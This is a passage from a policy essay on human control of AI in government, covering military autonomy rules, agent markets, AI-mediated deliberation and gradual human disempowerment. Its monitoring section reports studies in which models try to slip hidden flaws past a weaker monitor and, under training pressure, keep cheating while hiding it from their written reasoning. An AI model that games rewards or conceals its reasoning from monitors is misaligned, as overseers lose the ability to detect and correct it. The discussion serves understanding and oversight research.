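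Nguyen and Horowitz, in a pair of commentaries in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, both saw merit in the order's emphasis on accountability. Horowitz, who had left government by then, found more continuity than change, but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, was more worried about haste. He asked in a letter to Hegseth whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm.

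The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to its rules.

Congress, meanwhile, has considered putting some of those rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains, the draft would write the directive's review process into statute. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that an inspector could check:

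- operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation;
- fail-safes must allow manual control;
- the system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets;
- the department must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- no AI system may make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

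The records and incident reports matter particularly for this view, because people who set limits in advance can learn whether the limits work only by studying the results. Testing matters as much, but the outlook for it is worse. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that would have to check whether these weapons work as expected.

The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. But it would go further by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, which would bring the rules closer to the coordinating software that worries CSIS. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, argue that the Senate's work still leaves important gaps in protecting civilians.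 These legislative texts are all committee drafts, and Liang called the path to final passage uncertain.

### Agent markets with a boundary and automatic halts

Some of the most detailed civil designs come from researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and concern markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify economies of AI agents by whether they were designed or grew on their own, and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. They expect that, on current trends, an agent economy will grow on its own and be highly permeable, so a crash in it could quickly spread to the human economy. They would rather people built agent markets deliberately, as "sandboxes" partly sealed off from the human economy.

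On this view, people set the boundary before the machines act. In the power shortage, the six agents might bargain over provisional claims to electricity in a partly sealed market. A gate would check those claims before any real switch moved.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest using auctions to settle competing claims inside the market. They borrow from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources fairly by bidding with equal sums. If every user's agent started with the same amount of a virtual currency, richer users could not simply outbid everyone else. People could also set up a market around a shared goal, which the paper calls a "mission economy". The arrangement needs supporting systems, such as credentials that show whom an agent acts for and records that let investigators work out who was responsible for what.

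*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by several of the same researchers, addresses a different risk, that many limited agents working together might reach human-level general ability before any single system does. Testing each agent separately would miss this, so the paper proposes four layers of protection: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole group, and outside regulation.

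Circuit breakers are part of the market's design. They automatically slow or halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, and they can work in tiers. In the invented region, new agreements might slow down if more than 5 per cent of the supply changed hands within ten minutes, and stop at 15 per cent until an officer restarted them. People choose the quantities and thresholds beforehand, so the breakers can act even if no one notices the problem in time.

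Both papers propose designs but report no trials. Stock exchanges already halt trading in a similar way, but a power grid can't close for fifteen minutes as an exchange can, so the region would need a default allocation that kept electricity flowing while the agents were stopped. The boundary also can't isolate the agents indefinitely, because allocating real electricity eventually affects the real world. A gate can delay a bad bargain and give people a chance to catch it, but a person or a system still has to recognise that the bargain is bad.

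### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Some problems don't show up in simple measurements. For example, an agent might overstate how much power its hospital needs while the total traded stays well under every threshold. Because the agents would act too fast for people to monitor directly, people would have to rely on other AI systems to look for such problems and flag suspicious cases for human review.

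Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) tested this division of labour in *AI Control*. A stronger model, which they assumed might be trying to cheat, wrote solutions to programming problems. A weaker model that they trusted rated how suspicious each solution looked, and people had time to inspect only a few. Sending people the most suspicious solutions made it considerably harder for the stronger model to slip in a hidden flaw. So a monitor can be useful even if it is less capable than the system it watches, at least on short tasks where an expert can recognise the flaw. An unfair bargain between two ministries may be harder to recognise.

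Monitors work better if they can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but training can remove this advantage. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to monitor another that was learning to program. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught much more cheating than one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. An institution could unintentionally create a milder version of this pressure by preferring agents that set off the fewest alarms.

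False alarms are a more ordinary problem. Suppose that four of the region's 4,000 agreements an hour are harmful, and that a monitor catches all four but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The three duty officers would get about 44 alerts an hour, so each officer would have one to review about every four minutes, and only one alert in eleven would be real. They might soon approve the flagged agreements as mechanically as they would have approved all 4,000. A monitor that checks agreements one at a time would also miss the care home case, because no single agreement caused the harm.

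### Cases the rules did not foresee

Limits set in advance depend on somebody having foreseen the situation. Just Security gives a military example of one that nobody foresaw. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. If they do and break the law of war, it is also unclear whether the commander is responsible.

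The natural reply is that good limits include a rule for situations the other rules don't cover. The directive has such a rule, which requires a weapon that can't finish its attack as intended to break off or ask an operator. On a cautious reading, the drones should do one or the other.

This reply works if the system can detect when a case is unfamiliar and if stopping is safe. The first condition is hard to meet. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow could not detect that a husky in the snow was a new kind of case. Stopping is often safe for weapons, since a drone can turn back, but it is often unsafe in government, where an agent that stops bargaining during a power shortage may leave a ward without electricity. Advance limits are therefore safest for actions that can wait. For other actions, people need a fallback they have tested.

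The rules also become outdated. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date six months after it was written. NSPM-11's yearly review improves on the ten-year gap between the directive's first two versions, but it is still too slow by Rounds's estimate.

### Limits that loosen quietly

People can relax what a system's safeguards require while keeping all of them on paper. Just Security describes weapons that are technically able to act autonomously but that armed forces use semi-autonomously only because of policy. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator has made the final decision to attack. Removing the operator from that decision would require changing only a procedure, and perhaps a setting.

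In the American case, using such a drone autonomously to attack people would require the two senior reviews, unless the deputy secretary waived them. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, describes a provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it should last. Putting the reviews into law, as the Senate committee proposes, would stop a defense secretary from abolishing them by memo. Supporters can fairly say that limits written in advance are easier to defend than the habits of individual officers, because outsiders can see when the text changes.

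The public can object to limits set in advance only if it can read them. Senators and campaigners were able to argue about the 2026 revision of Directive 3000.09 beforehand because the directive is public. But the memorandum that ordered the revision also provides for a classified annex, and the public can't read any limits set there.

Civil systems would face a less dramatic version of this problem. If a software update raised the region's first threshold from 5 per cent to 8, the agents would behave as before on most days, and people might discover the change only in the next shortage. Requiring a named official to approve and publish every such change would largely meet the objection. It would also slow routine maintenance, so there would be constant pressure to exempt small changes.

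### Whose reasons the agents should follow

Someone has to set the limits, and in an army it is fairly clear who does. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals who exercise authority to achieve a lawful objective. If drones from two units select the same target, an officer above both units can settle the conflict, but no official has that authority over all six bodies in the power shortage.

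Suppose each of the six gave its agent sensible limits. The grid operator's agent must keep supply and demand in balance. The utilities' agents must keep compensation payments low, and the hospital trust's agent must protect every building the trust owns. The ministry's agent favours factories that make medical supplies. The regulator's agent blocks any agreement that treats one district much worse than another.

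The care home has no agent. Its contract with one of the utilities pays little for an outage, so it is one of the cheapest places to take power from. Each agreement takes a little. The regulator's agent compares whole districts, and one building hardly affects the average. After forty agreements the home loses power. Each agent passes the tracking test when considered alone, but none was responding to the residents, whose reasons were stronger than almost anyone else's. The tracking condition doesn't say how to rank reasons that conflict.

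One possible answer is an auction with equal budgets, which would correct for differences in wealth but not in need. Suppose an agent bids for the care home, and everybody in the region receives 100 credits for the day. The home's 60 residents have 6,000 credits between them. An office block next door has 600 workers who would each pay 5 credits an hour to keep it open, or 3,000 in all. The care home wins the first hour by bidding 3,001 credits, which leaves it with 2,999. It then loses the second hour by one credit, even though a resident on a breathing machine needs power every hour. The designers could give such people more credits, but then someone would have to decide how much each need was worth, which the auction was supposed to avoid.

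A more promising reply is for a body with authority over all six to rank the reasons before the shortage. A legislature is a better choice than the six themselves, because the care home would have no say in a ranking they agreed on. The legislature might put operating theatres first, and care homes and people on breathing machines at home second. The limit should then apply to the outcome, so that no care home falls below the supply it needs, however many agreements are made. A shared register could check each proposed agreement against the running total and reject the first one that would breach the limit, well before the fortieth. One official would be in charge of the list and would have used simulations to study how agreements combine. This would satisfy the tracing condition much better than a complete log would.

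This would reduce the six bodies' independence. A regulator exists partly to disagree with ministries, and it would have to accept a ranking that a ministry had probably drafted. The ranking would also leave some choices unsettled in a bad enough shortage. If there is power for only one of two care homes, both rank second, so the list gives no reason to prefer either. The legislature could prescribe a lottery for such cases. Otherwise the duty officer would have to decide after all, though she would now do so while both homes still had power.

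## The view that AI coordination could give people more say in government

The care home in the invented region had no agent, so six institutions' agents bargained away its electricity. People with a more hopeful view would say the mistake was to give agents to the institutions and none to the residents. They point out that most people control very little of government as it is. A resident can vote every few years, but to influence a particular decision she has to find out that it is coming, find others it affects, argue with officials and check what they do afterwards. Few people have the time, so organised groups with paid staff have a large advantage. AI agents could do much of this work for everyone else.

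Even successful participation can be very slow. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give the example of American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, experts and advocates objected to the old rules and, through many rounds of consultation, arrived at a new algorithm that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years, which is too long for a region that is short of electricity this winter.

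### Coase and the cost of making a deal

Economists call the effort of reaching and keeping an agreement a transaction cost, which includes finding the people affected, settling terms and making sure everyone sticks to them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low, a polluter and a neighbour could make a private deal that left both better off. Hovenkamp (2023) explains that Coase saw them as the main obstacle to using resources efficiently.

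Suppose a builder wants to pour concrete through one night, which would save £3,000, and the 200 households nearby have a right to quiet. 150 households would accept the noise for £5 each, 40 for £20, and 10 with babies or early shifts for £60. Paying them all would cost £2,150, leaving the builder with a gain of £850. But if each household spent an hour negotiating, and valued the hour at £10, the talks would cost £2,000 and the deal would no longer be worth making. If AI agents could negotiate for 10p a household, the talks would cost £20.

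In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagines such deals across a whole society. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his account, a personal agent keeps track of its user's preferences, such as a tolerance for loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A delivery lorry's agent pays a fee to enter a street where a child has asthma, or picks another route. When a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly, whereas today the factory could probably ignore most of those residents. Other AI systems audit public spending and look for signs of corruption.

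Krier would settle some community questions by vote rather than payment, giving each person an equal vote whatever their wealth. The state would still define basic rights, enforce contracts and forbid activities that risk catastrophes such as man-made pandemics. Within those limits, residents would gain some control over individual acts, such as one lorry's route, which they can barely influence now.

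Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious. They agree that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply. But they write about markets, not government, and regard the overall effect on people's welfare as an open question. One of their worries is congestion. When applying for a job takes almost no effort because of AI, employers get so many applications that they find it harder to choose well.

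If AI removed the effort of objecting, public consultations too could receive far more objections. A planning office can read 200 objections, but it would need software to summarise 200,000. The number of objections would also be a weaker sign of how strongly people felt.

### What cheap bargaining leaves unsettled

The builder pours the concrete whoever starts with the right, but the residents are paid only if they start with a right to quiet. If the builder had a right to make noise instead, the residents would have to offer at least £3,000 for a quiet night. Quiet is worth only about £2,150 to them, so they would get nothing. Krier accepts this and leaves the starting rights to democratic politics, so people still need a say in government that doesn't come from bargaining.

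He also accepts that poverty affects prices, since a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply just to get cash. Likewise, one of the £5 households may be short of money rather than unusually able to sleep through noise.

Some households also hold out for more. Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single offer. He thinks nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone gets the same price. This fails in the example because a price that satisfied all 200 households would have to be £60, or £12,000 in total, which is four times what the builder would save. Splitting the full £3,000 equally would give each household £15 and leave 50 of them with less than they asked for. The club could instead pay each household the figure it entered, but then households would gain by exaggerating. Easier communication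 doesn't remove this problem, and Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show in *Coasean Keep-away* that transaction costs can be high even when few parties are involved and nothing stops them from talking.

Bargains with the government are also harder to enforce than a builder's contract, which courts can uphold, because no higher authority can stop a sovereign from breaking its word. Krier, who takes this objection from the economist Daron Acemoglu, replies that public records of every bargain would make breaking one politically damaging. That is plausible where citizens can punish a government, but some of their power to do so comes from the state's need for their work, and AI may reduce that need.

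### Unequal agents

Any payment between £2,150 and £3,000 could leave both the builder and the residents better off. Their agents would bargain over the £850 difference, and the better agent would probably get more of it. If the builder's agent got all of it, each household would miss out on an average of £4.25, which hardly matters for one night.

It would matter if such bargains happened constantly. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues describe a possible future of "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. People would want their agents to negotiate more often, because that might get them better deals. A household that missed out on £4.25 a day would lose about £1,550 a year, and might never notice, because no single loss would be worth investigating.

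The evidence that more capable AI agents negotiate better deals is still preliminary. Tomašev and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) on negotiations between AI agents in consumer markets, in which more capable agents tended to get better results for their users. Those negotiations are quite different from a resident's agent dealing with a ministry, but it is hard to see why the advantage would disappear there.

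Krier expects prices to fall until nearly everyone can afford a good agent, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments could hand out vouchers for agents, much as they pay for public defenders. The comparison with phones is weak because a negotiator's results depend on who is on the other side, while a phone works equally well whatever phones other people have. Shahidi and colleagues say that if agents perform better with more computing power, their price could rise with the stakes, although they expect the benefit of extra computing to level off eventually. Vouchers could make bargaining roughly fair if it levels off early, but otherwise a builder negotiating with the residents of a street will always be able to outspend them.

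It also matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors and which may steer them towards the platform's interests. A council that gave every resident a free agent for dealing with it would create the same conflict of interest. A voucher that residents could spend with an independent provider would be safer.

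### The Habermas Machine

Bargaining assumes that people already know what they want, but a lot of politics is people working that out together. The political scientist James Fishkin argues that equality, mass participation and careful discussion tend to conflict. Elections count everyone equally but don't require careful discussion, while citizens' assemblies allow equal and careful discussion only for the few people who get a seat.

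In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could ease this conflict. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and ran experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, typically in groups of five. Each member privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The members ranked the top statements themselves and criticised the winner. The system used their criticisms to write new versions, and the members chose between the original winner and the best revision.

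To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and made one member of each a mediator. They gave the mediators some training and promised them a bonus for good statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would do better than an experienced mediator.

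Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side of a question rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so mediation may matter more than whether a machine does it.

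The machine's statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. Members in the minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. The participants met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

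This is good evidence that AI can help small groups write statements that their members endorse. It is weaker evidence about government, because nobody had to act on the statements and the machine did not check facts. Some critics also doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by a scholar named Volpe that Habermas himself never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. A statement everyone can sign may leave out the disagreement a minister most needs to hear about.

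This problem gets worse in larger groups. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that machine-written statements meant to win the approval of thousands of people might be short and bland. People would also struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included views that nobody held.

### Agents that speak for absent people

The Habermas Machine still requires people to write and read. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that requirement with a public website where agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and then joins discussions on its own.

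The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike, especially those written from memory. These had an average similarity of 0.745 on a measure where 1 means the same, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an agent had interviewed its user about the topic. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But in one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues think the language model's own leanings may have been replacing the information the agents had about their users. An agent that writes much the same thing for every user fails the tracking condition, because it isn't responding to each user's reasons.

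Users could correct their agents at any time, and the site emailed them every week about something their agent had done. Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents had done, but many probably never checked. Low and colleagues warn that such agents could distort decisions while making participation look broad. Weinberg (2026), writing for Carnegie California, a research centre, judges that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation well.

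A test in June 2026 came closer to real self-government. The organisers of a month-long temporary village in California offered participants personal agents. In their plan, published as Edge Esmeralda (2026), they cited Krier's essay and predicted that agents would broaden participation in community decisions more than they deepened it. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that the village ended up with 239 agents, which participants used in two quite different ways.

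One use was arranging introductions. Agents negotiated over whether the people they represented should meet, and the median negotiation that led to an accepted introduction took 4.9 seconds. The two people then took a median of 20 hours to both say yes. No introduction went ahead until both had agreed, so the agents' speed didn't reduce the two people's control.

The other use was allocating money. Residents set up 82 AI personas with written values, and the personas judged 35 proposals. A program combined their judgements to allocate $10,000, including money for 3D-printer filament, a trauma-imaging study and a hat made from recycled fishing nets. The residents didn't confirm the allocation before the system recorded it. One said that their persona "did vote pretty much how I would have", which is encouraging but only one person's view. Agents serving their own principals also used up the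 village's shared AI credits, a small version of the care home problem. The residents had chosen to spend weeks at a technology-minded event, so ordinary people would probably supervise their agents less.

### Danaher's argument about legitimacy

The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that something could still be wrong even if the agents did represent everyone well and reach excellent decisions. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government by algorithm. He modelled his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund accepts that some people may well know better than others what the government should do, but he denies that this entitles them to rule, because being right doesn't by itself give anyone authority over people who could reasonably object.

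Danaher considers algorithms in place of experts. If an algorithm reliably makes better decisions, officials have a good reason to defer to it. But if its reasoning is too complex for people to follow, they can't take part in the decision, examine the reasons for it or argue against them. Danaher holds that a legitimate procedure must let people do these things as well as produce good results, so an opaque system can lose legitimacy even as its decisions improve. One response is to resist such systems, which would mean giving up their benefits. Another is to help people keep up with them, for instance through human review or closer partnership with machines. Danaher doubts that either would work well enough.

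One could reply to Danaher that people don't understand government now. Few voters could explain how their tax authority calculates a penalty. Danaher's defenders can answer that somebody can explain it, and that a court or a newspaper can make that person do so. This answer is sound, but it requires only that some people understand the system, which a well-designed AI system might also allow.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that opacity can undermine legitimacy. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. A model would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the results. A resident could read her own table's statement and see where her point was dropped. She wouldn't know why the model dropped it, but she would know what to complain about. Nobody has yet shown that this works with large groups.

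A stronger reply is that people already delegate decisions they don't follow. Voters seldom know their representative's reasons for each vote, and they accept this partly because they can vote the representative out. A personal agent is much easier to dismiss. But being able to dismiss an agent is of little use if hardly anyone checks what it has done, as seems to have happened on Habermolt. Dismissing one agent also doesn't undo a bargain that thousands of other agents have made.

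People could avoid some of these difficulties by using agents to prepare decisions on rules and then making the decisions themselves. Before a shortage, the care home's residents could use an agent to explain the proposed priority list, find other people who depend on electricity and help them write an objection before the legislature voted. The residents would have a real say in a list short enough for anyone to read, but they still couldn't follow the agreements that agents made under it.

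## The view that human control will wear away even if each step is sensible

The care home's residents could influence the priority list only if the legislature cared what they thought. Legislators have several reasons to care, and one is that the state depends on its people for work, taxes and soldiers. Some researchers expect AI to end this dependence. People could then lose control of government through a long series of decisions that each looked sensible, without a coup or an AI system failing to follow instructions.

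*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view and applies it to the economy, culture and the state.

### Why states have looked after people

Kulveit and colleagues assume that governments and markets serve people fairly well, though imperfectly and not automatically. People keep them in line partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to look after people however anyone votes. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

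David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and they can refuse an order to shoot.

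The next premise is that AI can end this dependence. If AI systems do most of the work, tax revenue will come mainly from AI profits instead of wages. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace police and soldiers who might have mutinied or ignored violations. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws, which is now done by officials and judges who use their discretion. Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. These states tax their citizens less, their citizens take less part in politics, and their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

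On this view, competition makes the loss of control likely rather than just possible. A country that keeps people in roles where they are slow or expensive may fall behind its rivals in weapons, diplomacy and growth. AI administrators would also be cheaper and more consistent than human ones. And leaders would gain control over their own staff, because obedient AI systems don't take bribes, build a following or object on grounds of conscience. This last incentive is the most worrying for citizens, because officials who can object help protect them.

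Elections and oversight boards would remain but lose much of their power. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards would need more AI to understand the systems they were checking. Citizens could still protest, but the state would no longer need their cooperation and could often predict what they would do.

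The power shortage shows how small each step might be. Suppose that in the first winter each of the six bodies has an official who approves every agreement its agent makes. One utility notices that other bidders take the best offers while its official is still reading, so it lets its agent accept small agreements without approval. The second utility does the same. A week later so does the hospital trust, which has been left with the offers nobody else wanted, and its decision may well save lives. By spring no official approves anything, although every agent has tracked its own principal's reasons throughout.

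Something like this is already happening in the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that staff at these companies review only a small part of what their AI agents do, usually after other agents have made a first pass. It warns that once agents set research priorities as well as carrying them out, people may no longer know which goals the agents are pursuing or why. The companies are better evidence that the pressure to hand work to AI exists than of how fast a ministry would do so, because they face unusually fierce competition and employ people who like using AI.

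### Comfortable but powerless

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep or even improve their standard of living while their influence shrinks. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might get better, but citizens would find it increasingly hard to change anything the government did. In absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms or can't meet basic needs. The state might pursue its own survival and treat human involvement as a source of error or a security risk, and AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

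The relative kind would already be a failure of meaningful human control, and it would be hard to campaign against because most people would be doing well. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical version in welfare offices. Officials unite to defend automated decisions, claimants give up or protest in scattered ways, and the state slowly loses its legitimacy while still claiming to care for people. Every part of this scenario is already familiar from offices that don't use AI.

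Absolute disempowerment also requires that whoever or whatever controls the state stops caring whether people do well, and that people fail to reverse this while they still can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes the second condition in its definition, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

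### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Coordination between institutions makes the argument harder to rebut, because the result may not depend on what any one of them does. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described this problem in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing that friend's.

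Critch then tells several stories about a "production web" of automated companies. In one, software replaces managers first and engineers later, and in another the order is reversed. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax theirs too or decline in importance. Boards of directors gradually become unable to tell whether their companies still serve people. All the stories end with machines using up resources that people need to live.

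Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat, that corrects any move away from faster production. The region's bodies would face similar pressure. If the hospital trust brought back its human approver, the other five agents would make their agreements with one another sooner. If the trust replaced its agent with a more considerate one, the new agent would face the same offers and deadlines.

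Having a human make the final decision may not help either. In another of Critch's stories, two countries deter each other by promising total retaliation for any attack, and a faulty detection system starts a war. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, a human team decides, but it has public orders to retaliate and is acting on false information from the system. War breaks out in both versions because the countries rely on threats.

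Critch wrote all of these stories as illustrations, so the fact that several end the same way doesn't prove that the ending is robust. They are more useful for showing where to intervene. People can try to build AI systems that strongly object to pushing humans aside, or reduce the competition and give institutions more cooperative ways to deal with one another. Critch thinks both are probably necessary. He also points out that some agent-agnostic processes are good, and suggests that competition among regulators to find better rules could be one.

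### Measuring the loss and slowing it

If no single step looks alarming, people need a way to measure the steps' combined effect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the complexity of legislation, and how far elections and consultations still change what governments do. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer a more exact approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for RAND, an American research institute. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, and count "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a question if they agree.

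Suppose a panel of five people grants permits by majority vote. Any three members can decide, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of those groups is all human, and none is all AI. If they take a third seat, no group is all human and one is all AI. People therefore lose most of their ways to reach a decision without AI votes when AI systems take the first two seats, before those systems can outvote them.

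Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people can lose agency: fewer people take part in decisions, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems control which options reach the people who decide. In their model, the process ends when a single smallest coalition decides everything. They recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for elections, military uses and critical infrastructure, and regularly check whether people could take decisions back.

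A quota like that would be easy to check, but an institution could meet it with people who approve whatever the software suggests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents acting alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work drifts away from human values, important work could stop serving those values even while people still hold the jobs.

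A formal model's conclusion can also be built into its assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, and assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work. The loss of power in the model therefore follows largely from the wage equation. The definition also ignores income from property, which is a large part of the dispute.

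Besides measurement, Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They would also strengthen people's influence through faster democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent their users' interests. Finally, they want research into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping whole societies of people and machines responsive to human interests.

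Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. The limits give up some of AI's benefits, so companies and governments will have a reason to get round them, and a country that adopts them alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. The researchers write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human control. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, endorses their argument and knows of no good solution either.

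If people lose their wages, the obvious response is to tax AI and pay everyone an income. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. But this remedy can also weaken citizens' control of government. A state that lives on AI revenue and hands out the proceeds is a rentier state, which no longer needs its citizens' money even though they need its payments. Duvenaud expects many citizens to campaign more or less full-time for a larger payment, which would give governments another reason to weaken them.

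*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a long critique written as rough notes, suggests a way around this. The state could give everyone capital funded by AI taxes, and require them to keep it invested and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on next year's budget. A government could still confiscate the capital, but that would be more conspicuous than letting a benefit fall behind prices.

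### Can states choose to keep people in place?

One objection to the premise that competition forces people out is that governments already give up some efficiency for other reasons. They could likewise decide to keep people in the civil service, the courts and the army.

The strength of this argument depends on how much growth a country loses by keeping people in government. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One grows at 10 per cent a year with hardly any people in government, and the other grows at 9 per cent with people in every important post. After 50 years the second country's economy is still about 63 per cent as large as the first's, which it could probably tolerate. If keeping people cut its growth to 5 per cent, its economy would be a tenth as large. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate the loss, and their argument is much weaker if it is small, though even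 a small disadvantage might be decisive in war.

Countries could also agree to share the burden. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that such an agreement should be manageable, because a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If AI systems reliably do what their operators want, those leaders will have AI advisers that truthfully warn them that they are about to lose power and help them reach an agreement. Duvenaud answers that people can fail to prevent a disaster even when they all see it coming, as with the First World War.

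*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that disempowerment would damage the institutions people would use to respond. Waiting is therefore reasonable as long as those institutions work, which is a good reason to measure whether they do.

The rentier comparison is looser than some of its users suggest. The token-tax paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway also shows that a state can have oil money and remain answerable to its people. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites it as a mineral-rich democracy whose sovereign wealth fund plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs workers and taxes their wages.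 It is evidence that an established democracy can survive a windfall, but weaker evidence about what happens to a democracy that no longer needs its people.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

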